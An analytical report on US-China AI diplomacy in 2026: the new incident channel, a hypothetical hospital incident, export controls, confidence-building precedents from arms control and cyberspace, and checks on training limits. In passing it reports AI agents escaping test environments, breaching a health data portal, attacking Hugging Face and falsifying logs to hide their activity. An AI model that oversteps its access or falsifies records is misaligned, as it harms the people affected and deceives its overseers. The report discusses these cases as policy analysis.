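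American participants disagree about why the Chinese seemed unconcerned. Sullivan thinks loss of control felt remote to them because China was focused on spreading AI through its economy rather than on building a model that could do any intellectual work a person can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was so uninterested in such models or so ignorant of their risks.

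A statement signed two months before the Geneva talks partly supports Remler. In March 2024 several prominent Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met Western colleagues in Beijing and called for "red lines" that AI must not cross. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The Chinese delegates could easily have heard the case for worrying about runaway AI from scientists in their own country, so their dismissal of it in Geneva may have been a bargaining position.

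The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office, although he and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### How Mythos changed the American view

Sullivan says that he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they preferred a hands-off approach and showed little interest. They changed their minds in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer networks that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel.

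Mythos gave officials who distrusted talk of runaway AI a more familiar danger to consider, that of a criminal using a model to attack a bank. The damage would be much the same if the model acted on its own. Each government also had a selfish reason to talk. China faced an American model that might get into its networks, and the United States had to expect a Chinese company to build something similar eventually.

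Mythos may be only part of the explanation. Trump was about to visit Beijing, and a communication channel is easy to announce at a summit. The change of mind was also limited. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

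Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

Another possible reason to talk became public in September. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN report that an American intelligence analyst had asked a chatbot about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

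Huxiu suggests that this near miss led to the incident channel, since officials met two days after CNN's report. The timing is weak evidence, because the governments were already discussing a channel in May and neither has publicly linked it to the near miss. The case still shows a possible gap in the channel, which is meant for AI that gets out of control. The chatbot could have led American troops to storm a Chinese ship, but the channel might not cover it because the chatbot attacked nothing and broke no rule.

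### Two statements about one agreement

The first exchange under the new arrangement took place in New York in September, during trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry calling it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. Bessent said on 21 September that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line", according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

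Each government published its own account after Xi's state visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
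| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese government kept its own term. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology, but it could cause trouble in a written procedure, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person. A lawyer who read the word that way could argue that the channel covers no existing model.

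More importantly, neither government promised to limit anything or defined what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that during the talks the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The White House did not include that condition in its summary.

Both governments also signalled that their wider policies had not changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, repeated his warning against a drift towards global governance. In Beijing, a foreign journalist asked whether China had accepted the narrower American approach, limited to safety and warnings, and whether two countries could provide a framework for the world. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the UN should be the main channel, Sputnik's Chinese service reported. He added that China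 was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech in New York. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no opening date for the channel and no details of how alerts would work.

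Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His officials had reportedly dismissed a similar subject in Geneva. The statement was also easy to make, and China had already published similar language in its 2025 white paper.

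The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi's published remarks are compatible with it but do not mention the military.

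Even if both presidents did agree to this, the promise is weak. Commanders already decide when to launch major operations, so one could keep the promise by ordering an attack and still let software choose every target. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" by AI, then spoke only of major actions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

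Trump's position on rules was also unclear. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg article in Mint, cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. But on the day he met Xi, he told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

The separate exchange between officials was also due in November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had set it for the 27th and were working out the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the officials met and, if so, what they agreed. The presidents' conversation might satisfy the American promise of an exchange "by November", but it produced no published definition of an incident.

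### An AI agent disables a hospital

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would probably concentrate on incidents in which AI accidentally causes serious physical or economic harm. A hypothetical case would be an AI agent that escapes from an American company's test environment and disables patient records at a hospital in Chengdu, forcing doctors to postpone operations. Such an incident is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

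So far the governments have agreed to create a channel and, according to Bessent, to use it for prompt warnings about serious incidents. They have not published a procedure, so the rest of the hospital case is based on specialists' proposals and inference.

The American government would first have to find out what had happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on advanced models gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to state officials, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese rules from the same year give network operators only a few hours to report a serious cyber incident. The Chinese government would therefore probably hear from the hospital well before the American government heard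 from the company. The company might not know that its system was involved. OpenAI, for example, took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

Officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, and the answer would depend on which threshold they used. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely trigger. Chan's version requires serious harm, and the American proposal in September required a threat to national security.

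| Incident | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copies files from a small shop's website | Warn | Do not warn | Do not warn |
| An agent disables the hospital's records | Warn | Warn | Depends on who decides |
| An agent enters a missile-warning network but changes nothing | Warn | Do not warn | Warn |

The access rule covers everything, but it could give the staff more minor alerts than they can handle. Huxiu cites a British research centre that recorded 306 cases of AI getting out of control in July 2026, about ten a day, though many of these probably didn't cross a border. The harm rule would miss the intrusion into the missile-warning network, which could be the most dangerous of the three. A sensible compromise might require a warning for serious harm anywhere and for any access to military and emergency networks on a short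 list.

The national-security rule is the most open to dispute. According to Huxiu, the governments have not settled who decides whether a threat is serious, or whether one side may set the threshold alone. The country whose company caused the damage has a reason to call it minor. It would help if the country that suffered the damage could also open the channel and expect a reply.

Nobody has said publicly who would make the call. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither is the right contact for a hospital's engineers in the middle of the night. Triolo proposes dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Both countries would need staff on duty around the clock, because Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter.

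The first message could be short. The hospital would need to know which agent was responsible, whether it was still running, which internet addresses it was using and how to block it, but not how the model was designed. The software flaw that let the agent in would be the hardest thing to share. The hospital could not repair the flaw without knowing about it, but Chinese intelligence officers could use the same information against American networks that had not yet repaired it. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both governments can protect sensitive information like this.

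### Would China believe that it was an accident?

Suppose Chinese officials initially think the hospital attack was an accident with 80 per cent probability and a deliberate American operation with 20 per cent. If Washington calls it an accident only after Beijing complains, the officials learn nothing from the claim, because Washington would say the same about a deliberate attack.

An early warning is better evidence because it helps the hospital stop the attack. Suppose Washington would warn Beijing without being asked in 60 per cent of real accidents but in 15 per cent of deliberate operations. A warning would then raise the officials' estimate that it was an accident from 80 to 94 per cent (0.48 out of 0.51), while silence would lower it to 65 per cent (0.32 out of 0.49). These numbers are invented, but they show that a channel can also make silence more suspicious.

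The effect depends heavily on how quickly American companies report to their government. If the government learned of accidents so late that it could give early warning of only 20 per cent of them, a warning would raise the estimate only to 84 per cent, and silence would leave it at 79 per cent. Chinese officials would then learn little from the channel, even if the American government were completely honest.

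American officials could also hand over the company's records of the test. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. Even an honest government could therefore pass on false records.

If the hospital treated soldiers and its records disappeared during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese commanders might suspect the start of an American attack, and even a good explanation might come too late. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident should quickly reach both leaders if it affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. A hospital might not meet that standard on an ordinary day, so the governments would need a way to raise an alert's priority when tension is high.

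A warning line between the two governments would also need someone to answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A line between technical staff may be more likely to stay open, especially if both governments agree beforehand that they can give a warning without admitting legal liability and receive one without accepting the explanation. Neither government has announced such a rule.

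### Export controls

The dispute over chip limits that troubled the Geneva talks is still unresolved. According to Huxiu, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that limits on selling chips to China were not on the agenda. Leaving them out made it easier to discuss accidents, but the limits kept changing outside the talks.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that sellers now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

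Bloomberg reports that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. So while Bessent was offering China a dialogue about shared dangers, his department was restricting China's access to computing power. Many governments cooperate and compete at the same time, and Bessent did both openly. But a Chinese official who already suspected a trap would find it hard to treat the dialogue and the restrictions as separate policies.

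The limits could also make an incident channel less useful. To explain an accident, a Chinese company might have to disclose where its agent was running and on which chips. If the agent was running in a rented data centre in Malaysia, the warning could help American officials enforce the new rule. The company would then have a reason to hide the accident from its own government, and Beijing would have a reason not to pass the information on. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to use incident reports to enforce export controls, although neither could easily check that the other had kept the promise.

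The American case for the limits goes beyond the military uses of chips. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He has some reason to worry about how Chinese companies catch up. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. It said distillation also strips out safety protections, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice.

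China objects to this way of thinking and to the rules that follow from it. On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI and opposed the overuse of security arguments, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). A few days earlier, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, asked why AI could not be mainly a field of cooperation.

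But export controls have not stopped the talks. Xi received Trump warmly three days after the new rule, and the Chinese summary of their meeting did not mention chips. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, one economist says Beijing needs Trump's goodwill to stop further restrictions. The controls seem to limit China's willingness to meet less than they limit what it will disclose and promise.

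### The unofficial dialogues

Experts from the two countries began discussing AI and security before their governments did. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on the subject since 2019. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2, because the participants are scholars and retired officials who cannot commit their governments. UNIDIR met the Tsinghua centre in February 2026 to exchange good practices on confidence-building measures for military AI.

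Unofficial participants can explore a compromise without their governments having to defend it. A retired general can ask whether an early warning would look like a confession without anyone having to report the question as a change of policy. Unofficial participants can also do preparatory work that busy officials neglect. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. Their proposal was a draft threshold for serious incidents, which was still missing from the channel the governments announced two and a half years later.

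The Geneva meeting also shows the limits of this work. Leading Chinese scientists had just agreed that runaway AI deserved attention, but by the American account, their government's delegates did not treat it as urgent. Experts who take part in such meetings may be unusually willing to cooperate, so their agreement can be a misleading guide to what their governments would accept.

### How much to expect from the talks

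Some Americans suspect that China uses talks to gain time or concessions, which mirrors the Chinese suspicion of a trap. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind, obtains easier terms and leaves American companies worse off, and gives the negotiations over China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an example. Both suspicions would be more serious if the governments were negotiating limits on AI. So far they have agreed only to talk and to warn each other, which does not require either to slow down.

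Sharing test methods carries some risk, because a good test of whether a model can break into a network also shows an engineer what to improve in the model. The governments could begin by sharing how they organise testing and leave out the most sensitive tasks.

Former American officials told Chow that a dialogue would also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, an advantage that does not depend on trust. Chinese officials presumably know this and will choose their words carefully, but their questions could still be revealing.

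Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. The vagueness of the statements supports his view. However, such estimates go out of date quickly. Six months after the disappointing talks in Geneva, Biden and Xi agreed on their sentence about nuclear weapons. Eighteen months after that, an administration that had shown no interest in the dialogue revived it.

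Others think a limited exchange is a worthwhile start. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson expects no breakthrough but thinks a modest agreement could support later ones. This view is reasonable but hard to disprove, because supporters can describe almost any meagre result as a beginning.

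The hospital case suggests more demanding tests. Within a year, the two governments could name the offices at each end of the line, agree on a threshold and send a practice alert. They could do all this without trusting each other or settling the dispute over chips. If they had done none of it after several more meetings, McGuire's estimate would look too optimistic. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

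## Confidence-building measures and the precedent of cyberspace

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is a confidence-building measure. Rival states have agreed on such measures since the Cold War, for armies, warships, satellites and, more recently, computer networks. Cyberspace is the closest precedent for AI, because there too governments had to agree on how to use software that they keep secret and private companies mostly make.

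### What each measure prevents

Four kinds of measure are most relevant to AI, and each prevents a different mistake.

| Kind of measure | Earlier example | Possible version for AI | Misreading it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention declare their defensive research | Publish military doctrine on AI and the policy for testing it | Taking a defensive programme for preparation to attack |
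| Communication | Hotlines and lists of officials to call | A contact who can explain a malfunction at any hour | Taking an accident for an order |
| Notification and observation | Notice of large exercises, with foreign observers | Notice before a drone swarm flies near a border | Taking a test for an attack |
| Shared rules for encounters | Agreed distances and signals between warships | Signals that mark a vessel as uncrewed, and limits on how close it may come | Taking a routine manoeuvre for a threat |

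Suppose the navigation software of an uncrewed aircraft fails and the aircraft crosses a rival's border. If its owner has published a doctrine under which such aircraft patrol unarmed, the rival has less reason to expect a strike. If the owner also gave notice of the flight, the rival knows it was planned in advance. The two sides can then confirm by phone that the aircraft is lost, and an agreed rule can require the air defence crew to try a warning signal before firing.

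Some of these measures limit what armies may do, though not the weapons they may own. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for UNIDIR, Puscas finds that states have agreed on such limits less often in global forums than between two rivals or within a region. A European rule, for example, restricts how often a country may hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops.

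### Three precedents from the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American staff needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline set up in 1963 to prevent such delays used teleprinters rather than telephones, so that each side had a written text and time to translate it. Both governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in June 1967, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

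American and Soviet warships harassed each other in the 1960s and sometimes collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep their distance, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. Their officers met regularly to review complaints. This worked well because neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident and because admirals could settle most complaints without publicity. But the agreement could not resolve a political dispute over where ships were allowed to sail. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Soviet Union did not accept that they had a right to pass through its territorial waters.

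The most elaborate precedent is the Vienna Document of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 members in Europe, Central Asia and North America. The document grew out of the Helsinki Final Act and a 1986 agreement in Stockholm. Governments adopted it in 1990 and last updated it in 2011. Members exchange data on their forces every year, announce large exercises 42 days ahead and accept inspections. In August 1987, under the Stockholm rules, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Previously, the Americans had to rely on satellites and spies for such a view of the Soviet army.

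The Vienna Document failed in its hardest test, the Russian military build-up before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That February, Ukraine asked Russia to explain the troops on Ukraine's border, under a procedure that gives a state 48 hours to account for unusual military activity. Russia did not explain, and it stayed away from the meeting that followed. Belarus had promised that the Russian troops on its territory would leave after a joint exercise, but some of them invaded Ukraine from there on 24 February. Russia later stopped taking part in the annual exchange of data.

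The procedure could not reassure Ukraine, because the threat was real. Russia's silence was still a kind of warning, although other governments already had better evidence from satellites and intelligence. Such measures work when both governments fear an accident more than they value surprise, and they can then survive very poor relations. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992, even after fighting a war in 1999. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) cites the agreement as a long-standing measure suited to its context.

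### Eleven norms for cyberspace

Between July 2014 and June 2015, a UN group of government experts negotiated 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. UNIDIR (2026) considers these talks the most influential multilateral negotiations on the subject. The experts came from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States (Savage, *2015 GGE Norms*).

Under the norms, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or attack the emergency teams that repair that country's networks. It should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyberattacks, and it should respond when a country under attack asks for help. A state that suffers an attack should consider all the relevant information, including how hard it is to identify a culprit. Other norms concern reporting software flaws, protecting supply chains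 and respecting human rights online.

In December 2015 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, without a vote, calling on all members to be guided by these norms. The G7, the G20, the OSCE and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have also endorsed them, according to Global Partners Digital (2019). But the norms create no legal duties. Under the UN text, they also do not limit or prohibit otherwise lawful actions, so a government at war could argue that an enemy power station was still a legitimate target.

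In 2017 a new expert group failed to agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks, including when a victim may strike back. The following year the General Assembly set up two competing processes, an expert group that the United States wanted and a working group open to all members that Russia wanted. Both produced consensus reports in 2021 that reaffirmed the 2015 norms. Governments continued to endorse the norms despite a dispute that had split the forum. This is encouraging for AI, where they disagree about the law in much the same way.

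### The contact directory and the permanent forum

In 2023 the working group agreed to create a global directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each country can name a diplomat and a technical expert whom others can reach during a serious incident. More than 100 countries had done so within about a year. UN staff regularly send test messages to check that the contacts still answer. According to Puscas, states also agreed on simulation exercises to practise using the directory.

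If an attack on a hospital in Ghana comes through a server in Brazil, Ghanaian technicians may not know whom to call there. A directory gives them a contact, but it doesn't oblige that contact to help or even to reply. There is little public evidence that a call through the directory has calmed a crisis, though governments would probably keep a successful call private. Engineers who handle cyber incidents already had their own networks, and Puscas reports that many of them see the diplomatic talks as a rebranding of standards they have used for some time.

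In July 2025 the working group agreed by consensus to replace such temporary groups with a permanent Global Mechanism, due to start by March 2026. It has regular plenary meetings, two thematic groups and a review every five years, and it also decides by consensus. Its main advantage is continuity. The UN secretary-general's advisory board on disarmament found that states tend to stop taking part in stand-alone measures. For example, participation in the UN's reports on military spending has fluctuated, while its register of conventional arms has stayed useful partly because governments can reuse the same data for the Arms Trade Treaty. Military AI has no permanent forum of this kind.

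### Attacks that broke the norms

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at more than $10 billion. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya eight months later. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. Russia denies responsibility.

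States have also been selective in applying the norm against knowingly letting their territory be used for cyberattacks. In May 2021 criminals believed to be in Russia forced the shutdown of the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast. President Biden pressed President Putin to act, and in January 2022 Russia arrested members of a ransomware gang, including a man whom an American official linked to the pipeline attack. This cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Biden could cite the norm, but Russia seems to have acted when it wanted something from Washington.

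The norm on infrastructure concerns damage and disruption, so it is hard to say whether a state breaks it by hiding in a rival's networks in case it later wants to attack. In 2024 the United States said that Chinese state hackers had hidden inside American energy and water networks to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis, which China denied. The New York Times had reported in 2019 that American forces had placed code in Russia's power grid for a similar purpose, a report President Trump called untrue. A government could claim to be keeping the norm until it used its access to cause disruption, although its rival would have good reason to feel threatened long before then.

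These cases show that the norms did not stop several serious attacks. The norms may still have prevented others, but nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and rejected. A lull would not prove that the norms worked either, since governments also hold back from fear of retaliation.

### What a norm is worth when culprits are hard to name

An example with invented values helps show when such a norm could matter. Suppose a government would gain 10 from disabling a rival's power grid and lose 30 if other countries named it as the culprit and punished it. The attack is worthwhile only if the probability of being named is below one third. If a shared norm persuades more countries to join in the punishment, the loss might rise to 50, and the threshold would fall to one fifth.

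The norm would therefore prevent the attack if the government had a 25 per cent chance of being named. At 10 per cent it would not, because the government would probably escape any punishment. At 40 per cent, fear of the smaller punishment would already be enough to prevent the attack. A consensus norm can make an accusation more damaging, but it does not improve the evidence, and it depends on other countries being willing to act on that evidence.

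In September 2022 Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack on Albanian government services. The United States cited the norm on critical infrastructure when it condemned Iran, and then imposed sanctions. Within days of the break, hackers struck Albania's border-control system, and Albania again blamed Iran, which denied involvement. The norm helped the two allies explain their response but did not visibly change what the attackers did.

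With AI, investigators may also have to determine whether a government ordered an attack, a criminal misused a commercial product or an agent escaped from a test, as in the Hugging Face case. The norm of considering all relevant information before blaming anyone then becomes more important.

### UNIDIR's proposals for AI

In May 2024 Puscas asked officials from countries in every UN regional group to score possible measures for AI from 1 to 4 on political acceptability and on likely impact. The scores below are theirs, but the last column is a separate assessment of how well each measure suits software that changes quickly, that armies keep secret and that companies largely make.

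| Measure | Acceptability | Impact | Does it suit AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 | Yes, because it reveals no code, but it shows little about practice |
| Share good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 | Yes, because methods outlast single versions and companies can contribute |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 | Yes, because officers discuss their reactions and not their software |
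| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 | Partly, because a clear rule survives updates but outsiders may not see a breach |
| Publish how legal reviews of weapons work | 3.0 | 3.3 | Partly, if states also say which updates require a new review |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 | Partly, and best for visible behaviour |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 | Only if companies take part |

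These scores come from one workshop, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently. Gaps of a tenth of a point mean little. Officials gave their highest acceptability score to a strategy that each government would write by itself. They expected joint principles for the riskiest uses to have more impact but found them less acceptable, perhaps because the principles would involve a political commitment. The low score for a new expert group may reflect the burden on small delegations more than a lack of interest, since officials liked several ways of discussing safety that required no new institution.

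### Adapting the Vienna Document

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) argues that states should borrow from existing European rules instead of inventing everything themselves. He works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, so he knows the procedures well but may be inclined to think them useful. He does not expect members to update the Vienna Document soon because of the war in Ukraine, but he thinks they could apply parts of it voluntarily and countries elsewhere could copy those parts.

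He mainly proposes looking at hardware, because armies will not show rivals their software or admit its weaknesses. If a country stations surveillance drones with AI navigation on its border, he argues, its neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drones are there. Governments could therefore exchange their plans and budgets for military AI, discuss them at the OSCE's existing seminars on doctrine, and demonstrate new equipment. A country could show an armoured vehicle choosing its own route and still keep the model and its training data secret.

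Demonstrations suit tanks better than AI, because a tank's armour and gun will be much the same a year later, but its software may not be. The Vienna Document requires a demonstration when a country introduces a new type of major weapon, and new software in an old vehicle would probably not count as a new type. A demonstration could even make observers too confident that they know what the vehicle does.

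Miotto's proposal for accidents is more convincing. The Vienna Document has a procedure for dangerous military incidents, with contact points and a right to ask for an explanation. Governments could use it when a drone strays across a border, whatever software it was running. He also suggests that governments record the place, equipment and nature of each failure in a shared database. Armies might leave out their most embarrassing failures, but even an incomplete record could show that a kind of malfunction was common, so a government's claim of one would be less likely to be a pretext.

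### Registers and regional rules

*Trust by Design* (Marijan, 2025), a policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes a voluntary international register. Countries would report each year on their military AI, its safeguards and any accidents or near misses. Marijan argues that "transparency is contagious", because each new participant puts more pressure on the countries that stay out.

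The record of similar schemes gives little support for an AI register. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged forms about their laboratories and research since 1987, and Puscas describes the submissions as scant and inconsistent. Some governments lack trained staff, but unwillingness to report is the bigger and more persistent problem. Scientific change can also make the forms outdated. This problem would be worse for an AI register, because an army may use hundreds of applications and update some of them every few weeks.

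A register of procedures would last longer than a register of products. Marijan cites press reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system recommended. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so it is unclear how typical this was. Governments could report how much time operators normally have to review each target, what training they receive and who can stop an attack. These reports would reveal little about the code, and soldiers' accounts or later investigations might contradict false ones.

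Marijan also suggests regional agreements, such as keeping autonomous vessels away from disputed maritime borders or telling neighbours about AI surveillance along a frontier. Rules of this kind suit AI best. If two countries agree that uncrewed boats must stay 500 metres from each other's ships and show a particular light, a sailor can see a breach without knowing anything about the software, and the rule would still apply when the software is updated. Such rules do nothing about AI that analyses intelligence or recommends targets, because other countries can't see it working.

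Measures designed for states are hardest to apply to private companies. A defence ministry can report a flaw only if its supplier has disclosed it, so governments would first need to require disclosure in their contracts. Companies may also act without governments. When governments made slow progress on measures for outer space, satellite operators developed their own good practices to protect their investments. AI companies already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and limits, which Miotto mentions as a possible confidence-building measure, but they are less likely to do so for models they adapt for an army.

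### Can confidence-building measures do harm?

A state can use these measures to deceive. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), an earlier UNIDIR paper, lists deception, selective use and a change of course after a change of government among the dangers. In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union submitted declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly developing biological weapons on a large scale. Defectors revealed much more about the programme than the declarations did. Marijan concedes that the measures she proposes cannot solve strategic deception.

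Honest governments can also cause suspicion by making mistakes. If two agencies fail to coordinate, or an official fills in a form in a hurry, another country may find that the declaration does not match what is publicly known. For both reasons, a declaration is most useful as a claim that others can check against further evidence. An unverified declaration is not a good enough reason for a rival to reduce its defences.

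Another objection is that governments may offer confidence-building measures to avoid real limits. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted that such measures must not replace binding rules. Britain replied in 2023 that a treaty alone could not provide everything needed to reduce risk. It added that the measures did not rule out a later treaty and that states would need them to put a treaty into practice.

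Britain is right that states would still need a contact point if they had a treaty, but some governments may agree to a hotline and then say they have done enough. In September 2026, for instance, the United States suggested voluntary exchanges of information while opposing new law, though it would probably have opposed new law even if the exchanges had been abandoned. The European precedent is also reassuring, since the Stockholm measures of 1986 came four years before a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft across the continent. Improving relations probably made both possible, but the measures at least did not prevent the treaty.

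### The advisory board's study

The UN secretary-general has asked his advisory board on disarmament, whose members include experts from China, Russia and the United States, to study confidence-building measures during 2026 and 2027. In interim findings published in July 2026, the board expects measures for emerging technologies to remain voluntary and incremental for now. For AI, it suggests information sharing, common testing standards, regular dialogue and help for countries with less technical capacity. It fears that without such help, poorer countries could be left out of arrangements they cannot carry out.

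The board distinguishes measures that build trust, which often need long political effort, from measures that build confidence, which can work even when trust is low. A call about a stray drone can build confidence because the government receiving it can check parts of the message on its own radar. One board member, the law professor Thompson Chengeta, warned that minor technical gestures cannot restore trust that states have lost over fundamental questions of law.

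The board still has to consider whether measures for military AI should address accidents, hostile use or both, and whether they should apply to companies as well as governments. It meets next in January 2027 and is due to complete its recommendations that June.

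## Checking whether states keep an AI agreement

Governments can publish their doctrine or answer a hotline without giving up any AI, but if they agreed to limit AI, each would want to check that the others were complying. Researchers have studied how to check compliance most closely for a limit on large training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce an advanced model. No government has accepted such a limit, but it is the best case to start with because the largest runs need buildings full of specialised chips, and buildings are easier to find than software.

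### What a limit on training would require

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody on their territory may train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on advanced models. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A site with 100,000 of these chips would reach the limit in about a month, one with 10,000 in nearly ten months, and one with 1,000 in about eight years.

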